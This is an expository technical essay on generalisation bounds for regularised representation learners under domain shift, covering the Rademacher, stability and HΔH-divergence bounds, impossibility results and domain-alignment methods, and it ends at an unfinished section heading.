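# Out-of-distribution error guarantees for regularised representation learners, and the assumptions about the test domain they need

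## Regularised representation learners and bounds on in-distribution error

A representation learner is a machine-learning system that learns two functions from the same data. The feature map φ, also called the representation, turns a raw input x, such as an image or a patient's record, into a list of numbers called features. The predictor h turns those features into a prediction h(φ(x)). The learner is usually a deep neural network, with the last layer as h and everything before it as φ. A regularised learner chooses φ and h to fit the training data while penalising unwanted kinds of functions, such as ones with very large weights.

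Statistical learning theory gives upper limits, or bounds, on the error that such a learner will make on unseen data. The classical bounds assume that these data come from the same distribution as the training data, which is often false in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) mentions self-driving cars that perform badly in unfamiliar light and weather, and medical models that work in one hospital but fail in another. An out-of-distribution error guarantee is a bound for such cases, and it requires some assumption about how the new data relate to the training data.

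### The training objective

Given n training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where y is the correct label, the learner chooses φ and h to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ · penalty(φ, h).

The loss ℓ measures how wrong a single prediction is. For classification it can be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, though learners usually minimise a smoother substitute. The first term is the average loss on the training data, or training error, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the training error. When λ = 0, the learner minimises training error alone.

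Penalties come in two kinds. A complexity penalty, such as the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the weights), depends on the model itself. Shrinking a weight from 0.1 to zero reduces the L1 norm as much as shrinking it from 5.1 to 5, so the best solution often has many weights at exactly zero. If all the weights connecting a feature to the predictor are zero, that feature doesn't affect the prediction.

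An invariance penalty instead compares the model's behaviour across several sources of training data. The simplest version averages φ(x) over each source and penalises the squared distance between the averages. Suppose the scans come from two hospitals, and one feature tracks brightness, averaging 0.7 in the first hospital and 0.4 in the second. That feature adds 0.09 to the penalty, which the learner can avoid by finding a feature with the same average in both hospitals. CORAL, one of the methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested, matches the covariances of the features as well as their means.

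Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021), in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*, add both an invariance penalty, with weight λ₀, and a complexity penalty, with weight λ₁, to the loss. The complexity penalty is on how steeply φ changes with its input.

### Domains and the ways they differ

A domain is a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. One hospital's patients and their diagnoses form a domain, and the same hospital ten years later may form another. A learner fits a model to data from the training domains, and people then use the model in the test domain. In-distribution error is the model's expected error on new data from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution error is its expected error on data from a test domain that differs from the training domains.

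Any domain combines a distribution of inputs, P(x), with a distribution of labels given those inputs, P(y|x). Under covariate shift, only P(x) changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and applied to older ones. Under concept shift, P(y|x) changes, as when a revised treatment protocol alters the outcome for patients with the same recorded features. The two shifts often occur together, and Butler and colleagues consider this more common than not in healthcare.

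A change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes is easily mistaken for covariate shift. One article opens with a fictional case in which a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, where the input data have a visibly different distribution. Investigators treat this as covariate shift and reweight the training examples to resemble the new patients, with little success. The hospitals turn out to use different monitoring equipment, so the same recorded vital signs indicate a different risk of sepsis at each.

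The definition of concept shift also fails when the training and test domains do not cover the same inputs, as Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. If an input x never occurs in training, the training distribution does not determine P(y|x), so it cannot be compared with P(y|x) in the test domain.

A common measure of how far apart two distributions P and Q lie is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event:

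TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same outcome. If 30% of training patients and 50% of test patients are over 65, the distance is at least 0.2. It is exactly 0.2 if patients within each of the two age groups have the same distribution in both domains.

Researchers also distinguish problems by what test-domain data the learner can use. In domain adaptation, which is usually unsupervised, the learner has unlabelled inputs from the test domain, such as scans from the new hospital without diagnoses. In domain generalisation, it has only labelled data from the training domains. Adaptation is easier, but Butler and colleagues note that privacy law can prohibit it, since a model retrained on a hospital's records might memorise personal information.

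### The standard bound

Even when training and test data share one distribution, training error is a poor estimate of true error, because the learner chose its function to do well on the training examples. Theorists therefore bound the gap between the two errors for every function the learner could have chosen. Together these make up the function class F, which for a representation learner contains every permitted combination of φ and h.

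Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, state the standard result. Let the n examples be independent draws from one distribution, and let losses lie between 0 and 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every f in F satisfies

true error(f) ≤ training error(f) + 2ℜₙ(F) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The middle term, the complexity term, is twice ℜₙ(F), the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well the class can fit random noise. To compute ℜₙ(F), we give each training example a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability, find the function in the class whose losses line up best with the signs, and record the average of sign times loss. We then average this value over many draws of signs and samples. A class with a single function has complexity zero, because its losses don't depend on the signs. A class rich enough to produce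 any pattern of losses can have a loss of 1 wherever the sign is +1 and 0 elsewhere, which gives a complexity of one half. The complexity term is then 1, which is already the largest possible error, so the bound is vacuous.

Bandeira and colleagues motivate the coin tosses by splitting a sample at random into two halves and comparing a function's error on one half with its error on the other. A random split amounts to giving each example a random sign. If some function in the class can have low error on one half and high error on the other, then low training error is weak evidence of low true error.

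This bound uses the complexity of the losses. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, restate it using the complexity of the predictors, multiplied by the loss's Lipschitz constant, which is the most the loss can change per unit change in the prediction.

The last term is the confidence term, which allows for the chance of an unlucky sample. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 (95% confidence), it is √(ln(20)/20,000) ≈ 0.012, which adds about 1.2 percentage points to the bound. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the term only to 0.019, and four times as much data would halve it. Another version of the bound uses the complexity measured on the actual sample, which a practitioner can estimate, but its confidence term is larger, at 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), or about 0.041 here. With this much data, whether the bound is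 useful depends on the complexity term.

The proof starts from the largest gap between true and training error over the whole class. Replacing one example changes this gap by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to functions that depend only slightly on each of many independent inputs, then shows that the gap is close to its average with high probability. This step produces the confidence term. To bound the average, the proof introduces a "ghost sample" of n hypothetical examples from the same distribution as the training sample. The true error of a function equals its expected error on the ghost sample. A coin toss then decides whether each training example is swapped with its ghost counterpart. Because both samples come from the same distribution, the swaps leave every expectation unchanged, and they introduce the random signs used in Rademacher complexity. The training sample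 and the ghost sample each contribute one ℜₙ(F), which gives the factor of 2.

The swap is the step that requires training and test data to share a distribution. If the ghost examples came from another domain, swapping would change the expectations, and the bound would no longer follow.

### How a penalty tightens the bound

One way is to shrink the class. A penalty on the norm of the weights acts much like a hard limit on that norm. For support vector machines, which are linear classifiers with a squared-norm penalty, every penalty strength λ corresponds to some limit with the same solution. Bandeira and colleagues prove that linear functions with weight vectors of length at most B, on inputs of length at most r, have Rademacher complexity at most Br/√n. The weight vector that best fits noise points along the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its random sign. Because the signs largely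 cancel, that sum has length about r√n, whereas n inputs all pointing the same way could give a sum of length rn. With n = 10,000, r = 1 and a loss whose Lipschitz constant is 1, a limit of B = 10 gives a complexity term of 0.2, and B = 1 gives 0.02.

Limiting the number of features works in a similar way. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use an older measure of class size, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The sample size needed for a given error grows roughly in proportion to it. Linear classifiers on 10,000 features have VC dimension 10,001. If the classifier may use only five features, but the learner can choose which five, a formula that Aaronson and colleagues prove puts the dimension below 485. Most of that comes from the choice of features, which adds a term that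 grows only as k log p for k features out of p. An L1 penalty pushes a learner towards classifiers that use few features, without fixing k in advance.

A small function class guarantees a small gap between training and test error, but not a small test error. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, compare two classes of functions on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. One contains the straight lines a₁x + a₀, the other the cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each has 361 members, so bounds based on the number of functions are the same for both. Yet if the true function is f(x) = x, the class of lines contains a perfect fit, while the cubics fit most samples of three or more points badly. An invariance penalty also shrinks the class, by removing feature maps, but the standard bound is no better for it than for any other restriction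 that shrinks the class as much, so the case for the penalty has to come from shifts between domains.

The second way does without the size of the class altogether. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, ask how much the learner's output depends on any single example. A learner has uniform stability β if deleting one example, from any training set, changes the loss on any input by at most β. If losses never exceed M, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

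true error ≤ training error + 2β + (4nβ + M) √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Because n multiplies β in the last term, the bound is tight only if β falls as fast as 1/n. A squared-norm penalty achieves this. For a convex loss with Lipschitz constant σ and feature vectors no longer than κ, Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that β ≤ σ²κ²/(2λn). One example has a weight of 1/n in the average loss, while the penalty makes the objective curve upwards at a rate set by λ, so removing the example moves the minimum by roughly 1/(λn). Ridge regression, which combines squared loss with a squared-norm penalty, has a bound of the same form, β ≤ 2κ²B²/(λn), for labels between 0 and B. The L1 norm lacks this curvature, so the argument does not extend to it.

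The constants matter a good deal. For the support vector machine with 10,000 examples, feature vectors of length at most 1 and δ = 0.05, the terms added to training error come to about 2.5 at λ = 0.01, which makes the bound vacuous. They fall to 0.26 at λ = 0.1 and 0.037 at λ = 1. But the training error in this bound also counts correct predictions made by a narrow margin. At λ = 1 the penalty limits the weight vector's length to at most one half, so every example counts as at least half an error. The bound is therefore lowest at an intermediate λ. In general the added terms shrink as 1/(λ√n), so λ must stay well above 1/√n to keep them small. Bousquet and Elisseeff knew of no theory guaranteeing that a well-chosen λ would stay above that level.

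The stability proof makes a similar swap when it renames a training example as a fresh one, which is valid only if both come from the same distribution.

Neither route gives much of a guarantee for a large neural network. The stability result covers learners that are linear in fixed features, but a representation learner also fits φ, and its loss is generally not convex in the weights of φ. The Rademacher bound does apply, but Bandeira and colleagues note that the complexity of large networks is often so high that the bound is vacuous, even though the networks predict well. Ebtekar and colleagues write that it "remains unclear after much investigation" whether some refinement of these ideas explains this success, and they cite both negative and encouraging results.

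In practice, one can avoid this problem for in-distribution error by holding out 10,000 examples, training on the rest, and measuring the finished model's error on the held-out examples. The class then contains only the finished model, so its complexity is zero and only the confidence term of 0.012 remains, however large the network. The resulting bound holds for the distribution that the held-out examples came from.

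## Why these bounds fail when the test domain differs

The error of a predictor f on the test domain has two parts:

test error(f) = training-domain error(f) + [test error(f) − training-domain error(f)].

The first part is the in-distribution error, which the bounds in the last section limit. The second part, in brackets, is the adaptation error, a term from *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019). The standard bound does not depend on the test domain, so it cannot limit the adaptation error.

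Suppose a model gets 2% of 10,000 held-out examples wrong. With 95% confidence, its in-distribution error is at most 3.2%, but its error at a new hospital could still be anything from 0 to 100%. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the adaptation error, which is the increase in error from the original domain to the new one, is at most the total variation distance between the domains' joint distributions over inputs and labels. Such an upper limit is called the shift term of a bound. But estimating that distance requires labels from the test domain.

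There is an easier way to get a guarantee when labelled data from the test domain are available. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which studies language models trained on tasks with automatically checkable answers, bounds a finished model's average reward on a new distribution of prompts by testing the model on a fresh sample of those prompts. This is the held-out method again, with examples taken from the test domain. It is harder to guarantee anything without labelled data from that domain.

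### Two worlds with the same training data

No out-of-distribution error guarantee is possible without an assumption about the test domain. To prove this, suppose that labels are 0 or 1 and that a share p of test inputs fall in a region U where the training distribution has zero probability. Choose any labelling of the inputs and call it world A. World B has the same inputs and labels, except that every label in U is flipped.

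No training example comes from U, so the training data have the same distribution in both worlds. The learner therefore produces the same predictor h in both (or the same distribution over predictors, if it uses random numbers). For each x in U, h(x) is wrong in exactly one of the two worlds. Hence

error in world A + error in world B ≥ p,

and in at least one of the worlds the error is p/2 or more.

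With p = 0.2, every learner has an expected error of at least 10% in at least one of the worlds, even with unlimited training data and zero training-domain error. A learner that tosses a coin for each input in U has an expected error of exactly 10% in both worlds. One that matches world A throughout U has no error in world A and 20% error in world B.

The penalty makes no difference to this argument. Its value depends on the model and the training data, which are the same in both worlds, so for any λ the learner learns the same h. Unlabelled inputs from the test domain don't help, because their distribution is also the same in both worlds. Assuming covariate shift doesn't help either, because both worlds satisfy it: within each world, the label depends on the input in the same way in the training and test domains.

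The average error on U grows with the number of possible labels, k. Ebtekar and colleagues give a counting version of the argument in which every labelling is equally likely beforehand. After training, each label still has probability 1/k at each unseen input. With ten classes, the average error on U is therefore 90%, which is 18% of all test inputs when p = 0.2. They also consider drawing functions at random from those that fit the training data until one passes a held-out test. That function's values on all remaining inputs are still uniformly random.

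The argument also holds if the region U is rare in training but not absent. If U has a training probability of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 examples contains none from U about 90% of the time, and in those cases the two worlds again look the same. The expected error is therefore at least 9% in one of the worlds.

Restricting the learner to a small function class may not let it rule out one of the worlds, even if the true labels come from that class. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that three functions are enough for the problem to arise. Take a class of three functions on the whole numbers: one always outputs 0, one always outputs 1, and one outputs 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones. If all the training inputs are odd and have label 0, no amount of such data can distinguish the first function from the third, although they disagree on every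 even number. The same problem arises for any three functions with two labels. At least two of them must agree at each input, so if there are infinitely many inputs, some pair agrees on infinitely many of them, and the training data may all come from those inputs.

The main theorem of Yang and colleagues is about recovering the true function exactly, which is usually unnecessary, but they also prove a version for approximate learning. For any class of three or more functions, and any test distribution that gives every input some probability, there is a training distribution under which every learner fails at every sample size. This means that for some function in the class, the learner's error exceeds a fixed positive amount with probability at least one half. If the training distribution gives every input some probability, a finite class can be learned to any accuracy on any test distribution.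 Class size is therefore not enough for a guarantee, which must also state how training inputs relate to test inputs. For example, theorists have proved that certain models trained on all sequences up to some length are correct on longer ones. According to Yang and colleagues, such a bound need not hold for the same models when inputs are ordered by difficulty rather than length.

Smoothness does not guarantee low error outside the training domain either. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) compare sin(x) with the first five terms of its Taylor series. The two differ by at most 0.007 between −π and π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is close to 800. They trained a neural network on sin(x) between −π and π, then tested it from π to 3π. Its relative error was 0.3% on the training interval and 156% on the test interval. The same network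 with sin x and cos x as its input features had an error of 0.3% on both. Those features helped because the target was a sine. Measured against the polynomial, which fits the training interval almost as well, the same predictions were off by 99.8%.

With noisy data, choosing between two such candidates can be close to guessing. Aguilar and colleagues prove that if the candidates differ by ε (root mean square) on the training window, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no procedure that uses n training examples can guarantee a probability above Φ(√n·ε/(2σ)) of identifying the true one, whichever it is. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For ε = 0.001, σ = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the limit is 54%. Raising it to 84% takes a million training examples. If the candidates differ by 0.1 just outside the window, a hundred observations from there would also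 raise it to 84%, provided someone can collect them.

### A changed pixel, and Goodman's "grue"

The two-worlds argument applies even when the test inputs barely differ from the training inputs. In an example from Aaronson and colleagues, a network learns to distinguish photos of cats from photos of dogs, and the top-left pixel is red in every training photo but yellow at test time. Nobody expects this change to matter, but no theorem about in-distribution error rules out that the network will now classify every cat as a dog.

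For example, let x₁ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and x₂ be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The correct function is f(x) = x₁. An alternative is x₁ XOR x₂, which equals 1 when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1.

| | x₂ | Correct label | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, in training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog, in training | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat, at test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog, at test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

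The XOR function fits the training data perfectly and is wrong on every test photo. Here the set U from the proof above contains all the test inputs, so p = 1 and every learner has an error of at least one half in one of two worlds.

If the pixel is red in every training domain, an invariance penalty can't separate the two functions, however many domains there are. The feature maps x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂ have identical outputs on every training photo, so any penalty computed from those outputs is the same for both. A complexity penalty can separate them. For example, a penalty on the number of features selects x₁, the correct function, because x₁ uses one feature and x₁ XOR x₂ uses two.

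The penalty selects the correct function only because that function happens to be sparse in the features x₁ and x₂. Suppose the inputs are instead encoded as u = x₁ XOR x₂ together with x₂. No information is lost, since x₁ = u XOR x₂. But the correct function now uses two features, while the function that is always wrong at test uses only u, so the same penalty selects the wrong function from the same photos.

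Aaronson and colleagues trace this difficulty to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in 1946 posed what he later called the new riddle of induction. They define "grue" as green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter, and "bleen" as the reverse. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, and the riddle is why we expect emeralds to be green in 2031 rather than blue. Goodman argued that we can't simply dismiss "grue" as more complicated because it mentions a date, since which words need a date depends on the language. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" needs a date, since it means grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter.

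The date corresponds to the pixel. In a sparse model with two inputs, the time and whether the stone is an emerald or a sapphire, "emeralds are green" uses one input and "emeralds are grue" uses both. Sparsity therefore favours green, provided the inputs take that form. *The New Riddle of Induction* (Chart, 1997) gives the original definition of "grue", which is even closer to the machine-learning problem. Under this definition, a thing is grue if it is green and first observed before a certain date, or blue and first observed on or after it. No stone changes colour. The stones seen in training are green and the others are blue, which is how world A and world B differ.

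For neural networks, the choice of code matters in practice because the first layer usually mixes the inputs, which can turn a function of one input into a function of many coordinates. Aaronson and colleagues therefore also count the directions in input space on which a function depends, a number that stays the same when the coordinates are rotated. In the pixel example, this count no longer favours the right answer, because XOR depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂ and so needs one direction, just as x₁ does.

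Sparsity can still be a reasonable penalty. Photographs are not usually encoded in features that mix cats with corner pixels, and Aaronson and colleagues prove a guarantee for sparse predictors under a condition on the features that matter. But the assumption that the world is sparse in the available features has to come from outside the training data.

### Three assumptions, and what unlabelled test data can add

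It is natural to hope that the unlabelled test inputs available in domain adaptation make weaker assumptions sufficient. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that were common in the field:

- The inputs of the two domains have similar distributions. The measure of similarity considers only regions on which two predictors in the function class disagree, and looks for the region whose probability differs most between the domains.
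- Some predictor in the class has low error on both domains. In other words, the joint error λ*, the lowest sum of training-domain and test-domain error that one predictor can reach, is small. (The star distinguishes it from the penalty weight λ.)
- The domains differ only by covariate shift.

If the training and test inputs are similar and the joint error is small, an earlier theorem shows that plain training is good enough. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either assumption. Under covariate shift and only one of the two, for every learner and every sample size there is a case that meets the assumptions but in which the test error is at least 1/2, the expected error of random guessing, with probability at least 1/2.

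One construction for similar inputs places points on a line. The odd-numbered points are the training inputs, all with label 0, and the even-numbered points are the test inputs. The function class consists of thresholds, which output 1 to the left of some position and 0 to the right. With 1,000 points of each kind, any interval contains the same share of training and test inputs to within 0.001, so the domains are almost identical by this measure, even though they have no inputs in common. The test points could all have label 1 or all have label 0, and covariate shift holds in both cases because no single input has two different labels. Any predictor's errors in the two cases add up to 1, so its error is at least 1/2 in one of them. If the test labels are all 1, the joint error is 0.999, so assuming a small joint error would exclude this case.

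Ben-David and colleagues note that the two sets of inputs need not be completely separate, since each input missing from training can be given a very small probability there without changing the outcome. In realistic problems, the input space is so much larger than any sample that the same input rarely appears in both domains. The covariate shift assumption then has almost no consequences that data could contradict. Ben-David and Urner found, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, that even under much stronger assumptions the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the input space grows.

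Ben-David and colleagues also studied reweighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. Test inputs are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. The function class is again the set of thresholds.

Plain training puts the threshold at 0.7. This misclassifies only the training inputs above 0.9, a tenth of the total, whereas predicting 1 everywhere would misclassify a fifth. Reweighting ignores everything below 0.9, sees only label 1, and predicts 1 throughout the test region. Which of the two is better depends on the test labels:

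| | Test labels all 1 | Test labels all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 100% error | 0% error |
| Reweighting | 0% error | 100% error |

The learner receives the same data in both columns, so it can't determine whether reweighting will help or do harm. In the second column, the labels above 0.9 change between the domains, which is concept shift. Assuming covariate shift would not settle the question in favour of reweighting, because both columns satisfy that assumption if the training and test inputs above 0.9 alternate like the odd and even points. The joint error is also at most 0.2 in both columns, since a threshold at 1 suits the first and a threshold at 0.7 suits the second. The other half of the theorem, where the domains share a small joint error but their inputs are far apart, uses this construction.

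These are worst cases, and Ben-David and colleagues say that adaptation often works in practice. They take the results as a reason to look for better assumptions, ones that are precise, strong enough to yield a guarantee, and simple enough for an expert in the application to judge whether they hold. They thought very few of the assumptions then in use met these criteria.

### What the penalty weight can and cannot change

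If one simply accepts the shift term as an unknown, it is possible to write down a bound for a penalised learner under shift. Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, a single-author preprint, does this for a squared-norm penalty, with E training domains and N examples from each. With probability at least 1 − δ, it states,

test error ≤ training error + (2σ²κ²/(λEN) + β*) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2EN) + 2√2 · M · d.

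Here M is the largest possible loss, σ limits the steepness of the loss, and κ limits the length of the feature vectors, as in the stability bound of the last section. The remainder β* does not depend on λ. The last factor, d, is the average Jensen-Shannon distance between a training domain and a test domain. The Jensen-Shannon distance between two distributions is the square root of their average Kullback-Leibler divergence from their midpoint. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 to about 0.83.

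The middle term, the sampling term, is the only added term that contains λ. Increasing λ reduces this term and usually raises the training error, but doesn't change the shift term. The shift term exceeds M, and the bound becomes vacuous, once the average distance passes 1/(2√2), or about 0.35.

With p = 0.2 again and the test domain otherwise identical to training, the Jensen-Shannon distance is about 0.27 and the shift term is 0.77M. The total variation distance is 0.2, so the true adaptation error is at most 0.2M. For nonnegative losses, the constant 2√2 can be halved, which removes part of the gap between the two figures. The shift term is still a valid bound on the adaptation error of every predictor at once, including one that a learner chose after seeing the data.

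The sampling term is not sound. Zheng proves it for a predictor fixed in advance, then extends it to a learned one on the grounds that the predictor in the theorem was arbitrary. That step fails because a learner picks its predictor for having a low training error. If 1,000 predictors guess at random on ten yes-or-no examples, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is about 62%. That predictor has a training error of 0 and a true error of 50%. A valid proof has to account for this selection by measuring the complexity of the class, showing that the learner's output is stable, or using fresh data. Zheng's proof uses "stability" in a different sense, for how much a fixed predictor's training error changes when the data from one domain are replaced.

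The sampling term is also wrong, even for a fixed predictor, because the proof treats the effect of replacing a whole domain as if it were spread over N separate examples. With three domains, large N, and a predictor whose loss on each example is 0 or M with equal probability, the training error is at least one standard deviation above its mean about 16% of the time, but the theorem allows this at most about 1% of the time. The factor 1/λ is unproved too, since the proof derives an inequality for the unpenalised error and then substitutes the penalised error without showing that the inequality still holds.

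Older tools can still prove a bound of the same general form. Bousquet and Elisseeff's stability argument also works for examples drawn independently from several fixed domains, as long as one swaps each training example only with a fresh one from its own domain. For the support vector machine of the last section, with 10,000 examples in total, this gives sampling terms of 0.26 at λ = 0.1 and 0.037 at λ = 1. The shift term for p = 0.2, measured by total variation, is 0.2 at both settings. More regularisation, or more data from the same domains, can remove nearly all of the sampling term but does not reduce the shift term.

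Zheng remarks that nothing can be done about the shift term without access to the test data. This is true of the term as written, because it compares the domains on their raw inputs and labels. But the adaptation error of a particular predictor h depends only on the joint distribution of its prediction h(φ(x)) and the label in each domain. In the pixel example, the raw domains are as far apart as two distributions can be, but the predictor x₁ has zero adaptation error because its predictions and the labels have the same joint distribution in both domains. A penalty that leads the learner to choose x₁ instead of the XOR function therefore lowers the test error by 100 percentage points. Knowing beforehand that a penalty will lower the test error requires an assumption about which features can change and which determine the label.

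## First position: the test domain is close to the training domains

Perhaps the most natural assumption about a test domain is that it is close to the training domains. Domain adaptation methods often start from the intuition, stated in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014), that training-domain error is a good guide to test error when the two distributions are similar.

Total variation distance can turn this intuition into a bound, but it counts every difference between the domains, including those that could not affect any permitted predictor, and nobody can estimate it reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replaced it with a distance that depends on the function class and can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. Their bound holds for every predictor in the class at once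 and does not require knowing why the domains differ. It is small when the inputs are similar and the joint error is low. The last section showed that these two assumptions are sufficient only together.

### The HΔH-divergence bound

Take a binary classification problem with one training domain S, one test domain T and a class H of predictors. Any two predictors h and h′ in H disagree on some region of the input space. The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that S and T give to such a region:

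d_HΔH = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|.

Half the divergence lies between 0 and 1. It never exceeds the total variation distance between the input distributions and can be far smaller. In the last section's example of odd and even points on a line, the total variation distance is 1 and half the divergence is 0.001.

To derive the bound, let h* be the predictor in H with the lowest sum of training-domain and test-domain error. That sum is the joint error λ*. Wherever another predictor h is wrong on a test input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so

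test error(h) ≤ test error(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*).

By the definition of the divergence, moving from the test domain to the training domain changes the probability of disagreement by at most half of d_HΔH:

P_T(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_S(h ≠ h*) + ½ d_HΔH.

Two predictors can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so

P_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ training-domain error(h) + training-domain error(h*).

Substituting each line into the one before, and adding the two errors of h* together, gives

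test error(h) ≤ training-domain error(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ*.

A predictor with 3% training-domain error, half-divergence 0.05 and joint error 0.02 therefore has a test error of at most 10%. In the example of the odd and even points, the predictor that always outputs 0 has no training error. If the test labels are all 0, λ* is 0 and the bound is 0.1%. If they are all 1, λ* is close to 1, so the bound is vacuous.

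### Which terms can be observed

One can estimate the training-domain error from held-out examples. To estimate the divergence, one pools equal numbers of unlabelled inputs from both domains and trains a classifier to tell which domain each came from. The classifier must be one that marks the region where two hypotheses in H disagree. If the best such classifier has error rate e, the estimate of ½ d_HΔH is 1 − 2e. The estimate is 0 if that classifier does no better than guessing and 0.8 if its error rate is 10%.

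The estimate is not quite a guarantee, because the bound requires an upper limit on the divergence, and any domain classifier other than the best one underestimates it. Finding the best one is computationally intractable even for linear functions. Sampling error is also large. For a linear classifier on 1,600 features, the theorem requires tens of millions of unlabelled inputs from each domain to bring the sampling term for the divergence down to 0.1.

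The joint error λ* is even harder to estimate, because it depends on test labels. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled test data to estimate it would not need to adapt a model from another domain. They instead argue that it is small in particular applications, such as classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Book and kitchenware reviews use different vocabularies, but a single linear classifier could give positive weight to the favourable words in both.

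The experiments on these reviews support using the distance to rank training domains. When tested on clothing reviews, classifiers trained on more distant product types made more errors. But the bound's numerical value was useless, since the estimated distance alone was well above one half for books and for DVDs.

### Penalties that align the domains

The bound also applies when H acts on features φ(x) instead of raw inputs, with the distance measured between the feature distributions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues stated an earlier version in this form in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006). Their proof compared the domains on regions defined by single predictors, but the argument requires regions where two predictors disagree, which the 2010 version uses. They assumed that λ* is small for any reasonable φ. Under this assumption, a good φ makes both the training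 error and the distance small.

The experiment used a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on biomedical abstracts. The distance in the table ranges from 0 to 2 and comes from a linear classifier trained to tell the two domains apart.

| Features | Training loss | Distance | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 million original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
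| 200 random combinations of them | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| 200 combinations from structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning describes each feature by how often it occurs alongside features that are common in both domains. It had the lowest test error. The random combinations brought the domains almost as close together but lost the information needed for the task.

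A learner can also reduce the distance directly. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) introduced a penalty derived from the divergence, in which a domain classifier takes the features φ(x) and estimates the probability that x came from the training domain. Training adjusts the domain classifier to lower its loss, while adjusting φ to raise that loss and to keep the label predictions accurate. In effect, the learner minimises

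training loss(h, φ) − λ · (lowest loss of a domain classifier on φ).

This method, called DANN, uses an alignment penalty, which pushes the feature distributions of different domains together. Its objective covers the first two terms of the bound but not λ*, which also depends on φ.

### Perfect alignment with complete test error

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which this omission causes failure. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½ and label 0 below. Test inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above. A predictor that outputs 1 between −½ and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, labels every input in both domains correctly, so λ* = 0 for the class of intervals.

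Now let φ(x) = x + 1 for negative inputs and x − 1 for positive ones. Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so every measure of distance between their features is zero. The label is 1 for φ(x) above ½ in the training domain and for φ(x) below ½ in the test domain. The predictor that outputs 1 only above ½ has no training error and is wrong on every test input. Every predictor on these features is wrong in exactly one domain at each point, so its two errors add up to 1, and λ* has risen from 0 to 1.

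The bound still holds, with 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. It was no lower before alignment, because an interval can contain all the training inputs and no test inputs, so half the divergence is 1 on the raw inputs. Alignment moved the whole bound from the divergence term, which unlabelled data can estimate, to a term that they can't estimate.

A different φ would have had no test error. If we keep x + 1 for negative inputs but use 2 − x for positive ones, both domains again become uniform between 0 and 1, but now the label is 1 above ½ in both. The two feature maps have the same training error and the same feature distributions in each domain. An alignment penalty computed from those distributions is therefore the same for both maps, even though the earlier one has 100% test error.

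Zhao and colleagues also proved a bound that replaces λ* with the average difference between the domains' labelling functions. That term is zero under covariate shift, but only if covariate shift holds for the features as well as the raw inputs. The feature map in the example turns covariate shift into concept shift, because a feature value of 0.7 has label 1 in training and label 0 at test, even though no raw input has two labels.

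### Different label frequencies

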